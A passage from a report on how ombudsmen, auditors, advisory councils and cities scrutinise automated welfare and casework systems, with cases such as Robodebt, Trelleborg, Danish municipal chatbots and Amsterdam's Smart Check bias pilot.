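The researchers first interviewed four city staff, then used the interviews, the register entry and internal documents to map who controls whom in the system and who reports to whom. In three-hour workshops, they gave large paper copies of the map to two of the city staff, two people from a municipal ombudsman's office and two from civil society groups. Each of the six marked what was missing and answered eleven questions about the map. The researchers merged the six maps and applied a method from industrial safety that engineers have used in aviation and energy. An analyst starts from a loss that nobody wants, such as a wrongful refusal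 of benefits, and looks for points where someone could act wrongly, too late or not at all. The analyst then writes scenarios in which such a failure leads to the loss. The researchers wrote four of these scenarios.

In the first, a caseworker trusts Avola and approves a refusal based on out-of-date records. In the second, staff handle the resident's complaint as an isolated case, so nobody sees a pattern or asks the contractor to correct the program. The city sends incident reports to the contractor, but one civil society participant could not tell whether the reports covered people's cases or only technical errors.

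In the third scenario, the ombudsman asks how the contractor turned the law into software. The city hands over its assessment of the program's effects on fundamental rights, which refers to "legal tests" carried out before the city began using Avola but does not describe them. The ombudsman cannot tell whether the program's rules match the law, and so cannot give the resident a proper answer.

In the fourth case, an ombudsman or a campaign group is considering going to court and needs evidence. The register shows only that the city carried out a data protection assessment and a fundamental rights assessment. The city let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment, and they found no sign of rights violations in it, but no error rate either. Under the question about how the city measures errors, the answer given is that they happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached"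 to them. An outsider who obtained the document through a freedom of information request would still have no error rate to show a judge.

In one interview question, the researchers quote an admission in the assessment that the city had no proper tools for evaluating and auditing the algorithm, and ask why it went ahead anyway. They do not report the answer. They suggest the gaps came from a lack of expertise or resources rather than a wish to hide something, and the city's willingness to show them the document supports this.

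The third scenario somewhat underestimates the ombudsman. An ombudsman who finds the assessment too thin can, under Dutch law, demand the contractor's test results, interview the official who commissions the software and bring in an outside expert. The ombudsman could also check the facts in a hundred randomly chosen refusals, which does not require understanding the program. That may be the only way to get an error rate if nobody has recorded one.

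The two ombudsman employees added the least to the map. One said that their work was "more about the human interest" and that the map reflected a completely different way of thinking. The other pointed out that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was the only human contact it showed. They added counsellors and youth organisations that a resident could turn to, and asked whether people know which data the city uses about them. They were also unimpressed by the register, which one thought gave an "illusion of explanatory power".

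This attitude could be a weakness, because an office that treats forty people as forty separate cases may not notice that the same program handled them all. But one of the ombudsman employees raised the possibility of out-of-date records, the failure closest to the claimant's. Someone who asks what happened to a person will eventually find the wrong address, even without knowing what a rule engine is. The employees' reaction also complicates the proposal to write registers for intermediaries instead of residents, since campaign groups wanted more technical detail and ombudsman staff did not.

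This small study can show that these failures are plausible and identify what information the documents leave out. The finding that a document gives no error rate, for example, does not depend on the interviews. The study cannot show whether any ombudsman has ever got stuck in the way the third scenario describes. The views of two employees also cannot represent those of ombudsmen in general, especially since both worked in applied research. The researchers spoke to no claimants or developers, and they studied only one register entry.

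### Eight letters from the Danish Ombudsman

An ombudsman can also open an investigation without a complaint. In Denmark, section 17(2) of the Ombudsman Act allows general investigations of how an authority handles its cases. On 16 August 2026 the Ombudsman used this power to write to six municipalities and a ministry about AI, which will be a focus of his work in the coming years, according to Folketingets Ombudsmand's *The Ombudsman inquires about municipalities’ use of AI for case processing* (2026).

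One letter concerns Muni, a chatbot that 43 municipalities developed together. When a journalist asked it whom to complain to about a municipal decision, Muni gave the procedure for complaining about a parliamentary election and an email address for election matters. It gave the same answer on the websites of two municipalities. When the journalist wrote that the municipality had refused an application for home help and asked about the applicant's rights, Muni explained the rules on loans for tenants' deposits. Folketingets Ombudsmand quotes these tests in *Aarhus Kommunes chatbot og andre AI-projekter* (2026).

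The Danish Ombudsman learned of another problem when one of his employees ran into it while handling a complaint. Since June 2025, people who call Odense's main number have had to tell a voicebot what they want. The city describes the voicebot as rule-based and expected about half of the calls to go on to staff. The employee called the number and could not reach a person without entering a national identity number. The employee told the city in March 2026, and in *Odense Kommunes voicebot og andre AI-projekter* (2026), the Ombudsman asks how Odense makes sure that people can reach it in other ways.

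Both faults make it harder to complain. A resident whom Muni sends to the election office may give up, and one who can't get past the voicebot can't phone the city to report the problem. An ombudsman who relied on complaints about these systems might receive few and conclude that they worked well.

The third case began in July 2026, when the broadcaster DR reported that a decision by Glostrup Municipality contained a passage written by AI. The municipality called this a clear error, because its guidelines allowed staff to use AI but not to process cases or make decisions with it. *Glostrup Kommunes anvendelse af AI* (Folketingets Ombudsmand, 2026) asks what information the employee typed into the tool, how the municipality knows that the decision was correct, and whether staff have used AI in other cases. The last question matters most to other residents, because the applicant in this case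 noticed something odd and others may not have.

For most of the remaining projects, the Ombudsman relied on what municipalities had published about themselves on their websites or on their national association's public map of AI projects. He used the map to ask Copenhagen about software that reads the police certificates of people the city is hiring and alerts staff when a case needs attention (Folketingets Ombudsmand, 2026). The map serves him as a register, although it covers only projects that somebody chose to add.

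He also asked several municipalities for a full list of their AI projects, including those in development, and for any cases in which AI had caused problems. If a municipality uses software that looks for patterns in data to decide whom to inspect, he wants to know whether the municipality understands the software's criteria. Even an ombudsman with no technical staff can usefully ask this, because a municipality that can't say why its software picks out certain people will struggle to justify inspecting them. An ombudsman can also ask who is responsible when a chatbot gives wrong advice, and whether the municipality stores the chatbot's answers so that it can check them.

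The letters contain questions but no findings, and gave the municipalities eight weeks to reply. They were timely. According to Computerworld's *AI buldrer ind i den kommunale sagsbehandling* (2026), by late October new legislation was bringing AI into municipal casework in earnest, and the deputy head of the social workers' union was warning about the consequences.

Some Danish municipalities also have a citizens' adviser, a local ombudsman who reports to the council. Vejle Kommune describes its adviser as an independent link between citizens and the administration. These advisers can seek out residents who don't complain. Copenhagen's adviser investigated digital barriers with help from the city's councils for disabled, older, young and socially vulnerable people, among others, according to Københavns Kommune's *Vedrørende Borgerrådgiverens undersøgelse af digital inklusion* (2026). In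 Randers, many residents now use AI to write their complaints, the town's adviser told the local newspaper, Randers Amtsavis (*Randrusianerne bruger AI når de klager over kommunen*, 2026). This may help people who find official letters hard to write, but they can't learn from a chatbot about a program that the municipality never mentioned.

### Empty bank accounts in New South Wales

Complaints work best when people can see what an authority is doing to them. In the Swedish city of Norrköping, a municipal security investigator secretly watched welfare recipients, taking notes and often photographs. Two complaints led to a wider inquiry by the Parliamentary Ombudsman (JO), whose decision, *Allvarlig kritik mot Norrköpings kommun*, found no legal basis for the surveillance. Software that compares databases gives people much less to notice.

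The revenue office in the Australian state of New South Wales can order a bank to hand over money from the account of someone with unpaid fines. After the office automated these orders, their number rose from a few thousand a year to more than a million. People complained to the state Ombudsman that an order had emptied their account and left them unable to buy food or pay rent. Their complaints were about hardship rather than software, but they led the Ombudsman's office to ask how the revenue office was making so many decisions.

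The law let officials choose whether to issue each order, but the program made that choice for them. No individual complainant could have found this out from a bank statement. The Ombudsman asked senior lawyers whether the practice was lawful, and they concluded that it was not. By then the revenue office had added a step in which an official approved a large batch of orders at once, but the lawyers were not satisfied with that either.

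The Ombudsman, Paul Miller, centred a November 2021 report to the state parliament on the case. In a later book chapter summarising the report, *A New ‘Machinery of Government’*, he argues that the most common cause of unlawful automated decisions will probably be mistakes in translating law into code. A programmer who misreads a rule affects everyone's cases, not just those a single caseworker would handle. The error may not be obvious to any one person, and the authority may have trouble finding it, especially if an outside supplier wrote the program.

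Miller also explains why an ombudsman can investigate such a system without first deciding what kind of technology it is. His office looks for maladministration, which includes conduct that is unlawful, unreasonable, unjust or discriminatory, and failure to give reasons when an authority should. It can also criticise conduct that follows the law if the law itself is unjust. Avola's uncertain status under the AI Act could leave the claimant without any rights under that law, but it would make no difference to an ombudsman applying this test, which concerns what the software does.

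When Miller's office wrote its report, no Australian government had a general duty to disclose its automated tools, and agencies did not seem to tell people routinely that they used them. The office could not say how many agencies had such tools or whom they affected, so it set out to count them. In March 2024 it published a map of automated decision-making in state agencies and local councils, compiled with academic researchers. The agencies and councils reported more than 200 systems in use or planned. The map relied heavily on a survey, so it probably missed systems at organisations that did not answer or did not realise that their software counted. Even so, an ombudsman with such a list can ask about a system before it harms anyone.

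### Trelleborg's robot

The complaint about Trelleborg, the first Swedish municipality to let software decide welfare applications, was unusual because it concerned the software directly. A caseworker meets each new applicant, who must then reapply every month. If people reapply online, the program compares their income and expenses with the previous month and checks them against data from seven agencies. It then approves or refuses the claim, or passes it to a caseworker if something important has changed. About one in three reapplications went through without a caseworker, and decisions that used to take up to two days took less than a minute, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden’s cities embrace automation*.

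In June 2018 Simon Vinge, chief economist at a union that represents social workers, asked Trelleborg how the program reached its decisions. He was not satisfied with the answers and complained to JO in September 2019. The municipality then sent him screenshots and a flow chart. He still could not tell which facts led to a refusal, and wanted the "meaningful information" about automated decisions that the GDPR requires. More than a year after complaining, he had heard nothing from JO.

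The journalist Freddi Ramel got further by going to court. Trelleborg refused to give him the program's source code, calling it a trade secret, but the court ruled that it was an official document. He received 136,000 lines of rules in 127 files. With a lot of work, a reader could begin to sketch how the program made decisions, but would need the data it used to be certain. The files also contained the names and social security numbers of about 250 people, apparently residents who had contacted the municipality about welfare. They could not have complained about this because they did not know about it.

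The complaint produced a few documents and the lawsuit exposed a data leak, but neither showed whether the program had wrongly refused anyone. Vinge was not a claimant, and his complaint was about an unanswered question, so JO had no individual case to start from. Residents would have learned more from an inquiry into a sample of refusals than from either the flow chart or the code.

Akademikerförbundet SSR, Vinge's union, wants Sweden to appoint an algorithm ombudsman. In *Din kollega har blivit en algoritm* (2023), it argues that people don't know where to turn when an automated system fails to meet legal requirements. A specialist office could employ people who can read 136,000 lines of rules. But people who don't know that an algorithm was involved would still go to an ordinary ombudsman, who could borrow a specialist when a case seems to involve software.

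### A decision in two versions

An ombudsman who works from documents depends on the agency under investigation to supply the right ones. When JO, Sweden's parliamentary ombudsman, inspected the Stockholm and Gotland region of the public employment service in May 2025, the agency did not provide documents in the way JO expected. After the visit, it emerged that the agency sometimes kept two versions of the same decision, and JO opened a separate case (JO 2025).

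The agency explained that one of its computer systems produced several versions of a decision because of how developers had built it. It could not say when this would stop. According to JO, the agency promised to make sure immediately that JO, and anyone else who asked for a decision, would get the version it had actually sent. Until then, an investigator could have read a different version from the one the jobseeker had received.

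One jobseeker complained that he had learned only in May 2025 that the agency had ended his place on a job programme on 3 April. The document he sent to JO had "sent separately" in place of reasons. JO called it completely unacceptable that the agency's software restricted its ability to explain its decisions, and sent a copy of the ruling to the government. The software was an ordinary case management system, and JO could see the problem from the man's letter alone, without understanding an algorithm. Residents therefore have good reason to keep the letters they receive.

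### Childcare benefits and the limits of a good report

The Dutch National Ombudsman investigated part of the childcare benefits affair in 2017, more than three years before the government resigned over it. His August report, which followed complaints from parents, covered 232 families who had used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven. The tax authority suspected the agency of fraud and had cut off the parents' childcare benefits in 2014 without properly establishing whether each family had done anything wrong. It asked them for evidence without making clear what was missing, and took far too long to deal with their objections. The ombudsman recommended that it apologise and compensate them.

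He was right early on about how these families had been treated, but the government did not agree to compensate them until late 2019, after an advisory committee had also recommended it. His recommendation was not binding, and following it would have meant accepting that the authority had wronged hundreds of people, with others likely to come forward.

The complaints also covered only part of the affair, which harmed tens of thousands of families. Since 2013, a risk model that took applicants' nationality into account had been selecting applications for checking. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The Eindhoven families knew that the tax authority was treating them as fraudsters, but not how it chose whom to suspect. They had come under suspicion through their childminding agency, so an investigator would probably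 not have discovered the model from their letters and files.

An ombudsman could have found the model by asking the tax authority how it selected all its cases, not only these 232. The Danish Ombudsman is now asking municipalities the same question. Few people would have thought to ask it in 2017, before the Dutch affair.

### Robodebt and the withheld advice

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who oversees Australia's federal government, knew from the beginning about the software used in the scheme that became known as Robodebt. The scheme compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency, Centrelink, with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person did not explain the difference, the system often divided the annual income equally across the year's 26 fortnights.

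Averaging produces large errors for people whose income varies. Someone might earn 26,000 dollars between July and December, lose her job, then claim benefits from January to June and correctly report no income for those months. The system would spread her income evenly over the year, at 1,000 dollars a fortnight, including the fortnights on benefits, and calculate that Centrelink had overpaid her. She would then have to find old payslips to prove otherwise.

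After many complaints around the end of 2016, the Ombudsman opened an inquiry without settling each one first. In an April 2017 report, the Ombudsman criticised confusing letters, a system that was hard to use and too little help for vulnerable people, and recommended improvements. But the Ombudsman accepted that the agency could reasonably ask people to explain the differences, and did not say that averaging was unlawful. Ministers and officials could then point to the report when they defended the scheme, which continued until late 2019, when the government conceded in a court case that a debt calculated by averaging had no legal basis. By then it had pursued more than 400,000 people for debts they did not owe or that it could not prove.

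A Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, explained in July 2023 how the Ombudsman had missed this. In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the social services department had advised that averaging might not be lawful. The Commission found that officials had kept this advice from the Ombudsman's office and had set out to mislead it. It also criticised how far the department under investigation had been able to influence the wording of the Ombudsman's report.

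Complainants could describe the letters, the waiting times and the missing payslips, and the Ombudsman's office dealt with these fairly well. But complainants had no way of knowing about the legal advice. Investigators who rely on the authority to explain its own system may therefore fix the problems residents can see and leave the rest in place, with the endorsement of an official report.

The Commission recommended that heads of departments have a legal duty to make sure their staff do their best to help the Ombudsman. This would make hiding documents riskier, but an ombudsman would still need to know what to ask for. A municipal ombudsman looking into Avola could start by requesting every legal opinion the city received before it bought the program, including any it decided not to follow, and could make the same request to the contractor.

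## Can a city scrutinise its own AI systems?

A city that examines its own software already has the files, the data and the staff who built or bought it, whereas an ombudsman depends on what the authority hands over. The city can also test a system before it affects anyone's benefits, but it has more to lose than an ombudsman if it finds a mistake. Amsterdam's Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, is the best-documented example, because the city tested it unusually thoroughly, stopped it, and let journalists examine it. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw on the examination, and they published their findings in June 2025.

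### What Smart Check predicted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and passes suspicious applications to investigators, who can ask for bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit her home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which the Pulitzer Center reprinted from MIT Technology Review. The applicant may still have to wait longer for her money.

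Amsterdam city staff began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's initial review. They hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), they cared less about catching fraudsters than about keeping people out of debt, because anyone who is overpaid has to return the money. They projected that the model would spare up to 125 residents from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

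The model estimated whether an application was "worth investigating", not whether the applicant was dishonest. It used 15 facts about her, such as whether she had received benefits before, what assets she had and how many addresses the city had on file for her. *Researchworthiness* (a machine translation of the Dutch title), the city's Algorithm Register entry, lists the population register and the income department's own files as the sources. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid facts that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. The claimant whose former partner was still registered at her address could easily have scored badly, since the model also used information about applicants' housing.

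Staff could see how much each fact contributed to a score, because the designers had chosen a type of model that makes this easy. The model flagged everyone who scored above 0.56.

The designers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, which caused two problems. If investigators had been harder on one group, the model could reproduce that bias, and the city admitted that staff had some discretion over what they called "worth investigating". The past cases were also unlike ordinary applications, because more than half carried that label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

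### Which mistakes should a city share out equally?

Before testing the model for bias, the city had to define fairness. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* applies four common fairness measures to the first version.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
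| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the first three measures the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse, but when it flagged a Dutch applicant, it was more likely to be wrong. Both can be true because the model flagged non-Dutch applicants at a much higher rate. It flagged about 35 of every 100 Dutch applicants, 14 of them wrongly, compared with 53 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants, 18 of them wrongly.

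The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted each group to bear the same burden of needless investigations. It rejected the last measure in the table as too narrowly concerned with efficiency. The choice is reasonable, but the city could not have made it by calculation, because a model that makes mistakes can't be equally fair by all four measures if applications from one group need investigating more often than those from another.

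The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts check the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than people with it. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which authorities rarely do. By contrast, they wrongly flagged more women and more Dutch nationals.

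To correct the model, the designers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had needed investigating, they gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western ones. They did the opposite for applications that had been fine. The retrained model wrongly flagged both groups at almost the same rate, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

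The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and the correction widened that gap. Men remained at a disadvantage because the designers had corrected only for nationality. The city could have expected some trouble, since a researcher named Goedhart had completed a study of fairness corrections at its own offices in October 2020. *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, from the Dutch statistics office CBS, reports her conclusion that such corrections don't always deliver what they promise and that much depends on the quality of the original data.

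### The live pilot

In 2023 the city tried the retrained model on nearly 1,600 new applications. According to the register, the pilot ran from April to July, but Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August. This time the results affected people. If the model flagged an application, an enforcement officer checked whether it deserved investigation, a colleague investigated it, and an official in another department decided on the benefit.

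The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than people of other nationalities. The model was also supposed to reduce the number of investigations, but it increased them, and the chance that an investigation found something hardly changed. The bias is harder to explain than the increase in investigations, which Lighthouse Reports thinks happened because the city set the threshold for flagging too low, a mistake it could easily have corrected.

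Some of the bias may have been due to chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would mean it wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men. Chance could easily produce a gap of 18 people between two groups of 800. A larger trial might have settled this. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing because the city could not say for certain that the model didn't discriminate.

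The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain. According to the Pulitzer Center reprint, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. But Lighthouse Reports, which had the city run tests on the pilot data, found that the model had fully replaced the caseworker's check. If so, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' earlier performance.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he had decided to stop the pilot. He later said that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that some parties would rightly have criticised him. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte.

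### Did the safeguards work?

The city's checks clearly worked in some ways. The first model, which was biased against migrants, never affected a live application. The city kept measuring after launch and stopped using the system within months. By contrast, Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its own welfare fraud model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and the French family benefits agency had never audited its model for bias.

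But the decision to stop depended on one alderman's judgement. The staff closest to the model wanted to continue, and a different alderman might have let them. The number of investigations also rose during the pilot, so some applicants probably went through one that a caseworker would have spared them.

The city also stopped the software without dealing with the bias it had found in its caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that ending the pilot was a decision to return to a process that has its own biases. The city promised a report on human bias in welfare decisions but postponed it several times. It does measure applicants' satisfaction, and they rated its handling of welfare applications 8 out of 10 in 2023, according to a letter to the council from Gemeente Amsterdam, the city government. That average could hide a great deal of unfairness to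 the few applicants whom caseworkers wrongly send to investigators.

The register entry for Smart Check doesn't include the pilot's results. It marks the system as out of use and gives September 2023 as its end date. The city last edited it in September 2025, but the entry still lists the system's expected advantages. These include treating groups more equally than caseworkers do and being better at choosing whom to investigate, neither of which the pilot confirmed.

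### Did the city listen to its clients too late?

Dutch cities must let people on welfare advise them on carrying out the welfare law. Amsterdam did this through its Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others. City staff presented Smart Check to it in autumn 2021, two years after starting work on the system. After two more meetings and some changes to the model, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. It argued that using an algorithm on everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

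The pilot was still more than a year away, so the city had time to act on this. It took some of the advice, reducing the number of facts the model used and removing age. But the clients had no say in whether the city built the model at all. De Koning doubts they would have accepted it, and thinks the council was too emotional about the benefits system. That may be true, but people who have had investigators in their homes know things about that system that data scientists don't.

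The pilot partly confirmed the clients' fear of discrimination. The model wrongly flagged some groups more than others, though not the migrants whom earlier Dutch systems had harmed. The clients' argument that the system was disproportionate is harder to settle. Smart Check looked for errors of all kinds, so the 3% fraud rate understates how many applications it might usefully have caught. But the argument didn't depend on bias, so making the model perfectly fair would not have resolved it. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare and had not applied. The law that the lower house approved in September 2026 would let cities use personal data for much the same purpose.

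Amsterdam abolished its Participation Council soon after the pilot ended. The mayor and aldermen proposed this on 12 December 2023, and the city council agreed the following month because an evaluation had found that the Participation Council was not working properly, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024). The decision does not link the abolition to Smart Check. But welfare clients had no council of their own for a year, and the city instead consulted organisations that represented them.

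Its successor dates from January 2025. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), the new council has six to twelve members and may advise on plans and projects as well as finished policy, whether asked to or not. The mayor and aldermen must give it adequate information in good time and consider its advice, but may ignore advice that arrives late. The council normally has six weeks to respond and can ask for up to four more. Six weeks is long enough to comment on a new form, but hardly long enough for volunteers to judge a statistical model. Former members of the old council can't join. The city wanted to give others a turn, but the rule also excludes everyone who spent six months questioning Smart Check.

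In October 2025 the city opened the council to people who are neither clients nor their representatives, such as professionals and volunteers who know clients well. The city aims to keep at least six seats for clients and their organisations, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *wijziging van de Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025). The change could bring in useful expertise, perhaps including someone who understands models, but it could also reduce the influence of clients and their representatives, who objected last time.

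Other cities have also consulted residents late. In Nijmegen, the council of welfare clients complained in 2022 that a project unrelated to AI was already running when the city told them about it (Cliëntenraad Participatiewet, *(ongevraagd) advies 'Doe Je Mee'-project*, 2022). Cities can also ask residents earlier and more generally. IEAI (2025), a research institute in Munich, used workshops in Amsterdam to find out what residents value in the city's use of AI. Such workshops can reach people before a project exists, but participants can't object to a model that nobody has proposed yet.

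### Other checks, and when they can act

A city that buys software has its best chance to demand information before it signs the contract. Amsterdam published standard clauses for buying algorithms in 2020. A group convened by the European Commission built on them for its own model clauses, which it updated in March 2025. The European clauses require the supplier to document the system, cooperate with audits and help the city explain results to the people affected. Using the clauses is voluntary, and there is little public evidence of what they have changed in practice.

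The Smart Check case suggests what the clauses could achieve. Because city staff had built the model, no supplier could claim it as a trade secret, and Amsterdam handed over the code and documents as soon as Lighthouse Reports asked. Trelleborg's welfare software did a similar job, but a journalist had to go to court to see its code. The city that uses Avola, the rule engine for welfare claims, would have benefited from a simpler clause requiring the contractor to count and report errors. A city whose contract lacks such a clause may have to wait until renewal to add one.

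A city can also assess a system's impact before using it. From December 2027, the AI Act will require authorities to do this for many high-risk systems. Amsterdam studied Smart Check's effects on personal data and fundamental rights, among other things. The safeguards it lists in the register include training, instructions to keep staff from trusting the score too much, and close monitoring during the pilot. The monitoring mattered most because it revealed bias that earlier tests had missed.

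An assessment written before launch can't replace monitoring. Hilde Weerts, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, argues that you can only really establish discrimination once it has happened, according to Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*. In October 2024 the Dutch data protection authority set five conditions under which authorities may profile people by risk without a special law. Two of them are to look for possible discrimination beforehand and to check periodically whether it occurs anyway. In *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*, Çapkurt (2025) doubts that the five conditions are enough, because human rights law imposes further requirements.

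Residents can't always see whether a city has assessed an AI system's impact. Amsterdam uses a face-comparison system to help prevent people from registering under someone else's identity. The city classes the system as impactful but has left the field for impact assessments blank, according to Algorithm Register's *Municipality of Amsterdam*. It may have done an assessment without disclosing it.

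The city council, the only one of these bodies that voters elect, learned about Smart Check in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that staff were informing the council rather than asking it. She thought the many protocols obscured political questions, such as what kinds of profiling the city considers justified. A vote would have forced councillors to answer them in public.

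In California, elected bodies must approve how their police use military-style equipment. In November 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors agreed to let the police use remote-controlled robots to kill people in extreme cases, then reversed the decision a week later after protests. The robots were not AI, but the rule gave residents a chance to object before the police had used one this way under the new policy. Councils can't vote on every program, so a city would have to reserve votes for systems that can seriously harm people, which would give officials a reason to describe their systems as harmless.

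An auditor can test those descriptions. In 2023 Amsterdam's audit office examined three programs used to detect illegal passenger boats, detect illegal subletting and process welfare applications from self-employed people. Çapkurt reports that the audit office concluded that all three profiled people, though the mayor and aldermen had concluded that none did. The office suggested that officials and suppliers might avoid the word "profiling" because it sounds bad. The classification matters to residents because the Dutch exemption for automated decisions does not cover profiling. By June 2026 the register marked a model for detecting illegal subletting as out of use, though the audit may not have been the reason.

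Audit offices usually examine a system after it is in use. Gothenburg's auditors found the faults in its school placement program only after the city had placed the children. But auditors can find things that nobody inside the city government was looking for, and in Rotterdam they counted far more risky algorithms than the city had registered.

Journalists and researchers can do similar work if a city lets them. European privacy law prevented Amsterdam from giving Lighthouse Reports the records of individual applicants, so the journalists wrote the tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the journalists received only totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as the first arrangement of its kind that its staff know of. The journalists had to trust the city to report the totals honestly, and saw no sign that it hadn't. They also found that the city could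 not exactly reproduce its own earlier analysis because it couldn't recreate its split between training and test data. Auditors will have the same problem unless cities keep the exact data and settings behind each result.

Checks on AI systems that public authorities already use are still rare. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an independent audit of a public employment agency's system over five years of real decisions, notes how little evidence there is on how such systems behave in use.

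### What a city loses by finding its own mistakes

A city that finds an error in its software may have to reopen old cases, pay people what it owes them and explain why it spent money on something that didn't work. Staff who have worked on a system for years may see their project cancelled. A city that never looks for errors avoids all this for as long as nobody else finds them. In Rotterdam, Lighthouse Reports found bias in the city's model, and the city had to suspend it. Wieringa, Elschot and colleagues (2023), in *Werken aan verantwoorde algoritmisering*, Rotterdam's own evaluation of how it governs algorithms, write that anyone who exposes themselves to criticism over algorithms has to be brave.

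When Amsterdam first gave Lighthouse Reports its files, the city believed it had built a fair model, so the files seemed likely to make it look good. To its credit, it kept cooperating after the pilot failed. Once the bias figures existed, Groot Wassink also faced a greater political risk from continuing the pilot than from stopping it. The bias among caseworkers carried no such risk, because few people knew about it and there was no pilot to cancel. That may be partly why the report on it was repeatedly delayed.

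Cities can reduce the conflict of interest by involving outsiders, publishing the findings and funding scrutiny from a budget that the people under scrutiny don't control. Amsterdam has three bodies that do this to different degrees. The Personal Data Commission is a panel of outside experts in law, ethics and technology. Its rules are in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Reglement van de Commissie Persoonsgegevens Amsterdam 2021* (2021). The other two are the new council of welfare clients and the audit office, whose independence is based on national law.

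| | Personal Data Commission | Council of welfare clients | Audit office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the members | Mayor and aldermen | Mayor and aldermen | City council |
| Who can't join | City employees, aldermen and councillors | Aldermen, councillors and staff who carry out the welfare law | City employees, aldermen and councillors |
| Does it publish its findings? | Yes, unless it decides that a matter is confidential | No duty in its rules | Yes |
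| Must the city respond? | Officials must give reasons for departing from its advice | The aldermen must consider advice that arrives on time | The aldermen may comment before publication |
| Who pays | The city pays a fee per meeting and employs its secretary | The city pays expenses and provides staff | The city council must provide the money it needs |

Of the two advisory bodies, the commission has the stronger rules on publication and response, but it approved Smart Check. Its advice on the model dates from May 2023, according to *De Commissie Persoonsgegevens Amsterdam* (Janssen, 2025), an editorial that two of the commission's vice-chairs commented on before publication. If the pilot began in April, the advice came too late to delay it. Janssen argues that a permanent commission close to the organisation builds up knowledge that hired consultants would take with them when they left.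 That closeness probably makes the commission better informed, but it could also make its members more sympathetic to staff who have tried hard to do things properly.

Outside members are therefore not enough. The commission, Deloitte and the city's own data protection officer all approved the project. Among the bodies the city formally consulted, only the one whose members knew what it was like to be investigated told it to stop. A city should probably consult both outside experts and clients, and publish the advice of both.

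A duty to publish works best if it covers results as well as plans. Amsterdam described Smart Check's expected benefits in a public register before the pilot but never added the results. A rule requiring a published report on every pilot, with error rates for each group and a deadline set before the pilot starts, would take the decision away from officials who might prefer to wait.

A separate budget matters most to the welfare clients on the council, who under the new rules depend on city staff to explain complicated policies and write up their advice. The city arranged this to relieve volunteers of paperwork, and members decide what the advice says. But if the city proposes another model, its own employees will explain it to the council. With a small budget of its own, the council could hire a statistician to check their explanation.

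## Where do local institutions get the skills and money for this work?

A statistician's fee is small compared with the cost of a city's AI project, but a local institution still needs money to pay it and someone who knows what to ask the statistician to check. Libraries, ombudsmen and city departments all have this problem, though they lack different things.

| Job | Staff time | Knowledge | Documents |
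|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with an online form | Regular desk hours | The login, the form, privacy rules | The resident's own papers |
| Teaching a class on AI | Preparation and teaching | Enough to lead a discussion | Course materials, ideally a real decision letter |
| Investigating a system after complaints | An investigator for weeks or months | Administrative law, sometimes statistics | Case files, contracts, legal advice, test results |
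| Checking a system before buying it | Purchasing, legal and IT staff | Contracts, data protection, how to read test results | The supplier's account of its data and tests |
| Monitoring a system in use | Some staff for as long as it runs | Statistics and the rules the system applies | Individual decisions and what became of them |

Libraries mainly need people's time. A volunteer can learn how a login page works in an afternoon, but also has to be there when visitors need help. Ombudsmen already have lawyers and the power to demand documents, and can get outside technical help for a single project, as the New South Wales Ombudsman did when academic researchers helped map the state's automated systems. Cities need technical staff the longest, because a model that is accurate at launch may become less accurate later.

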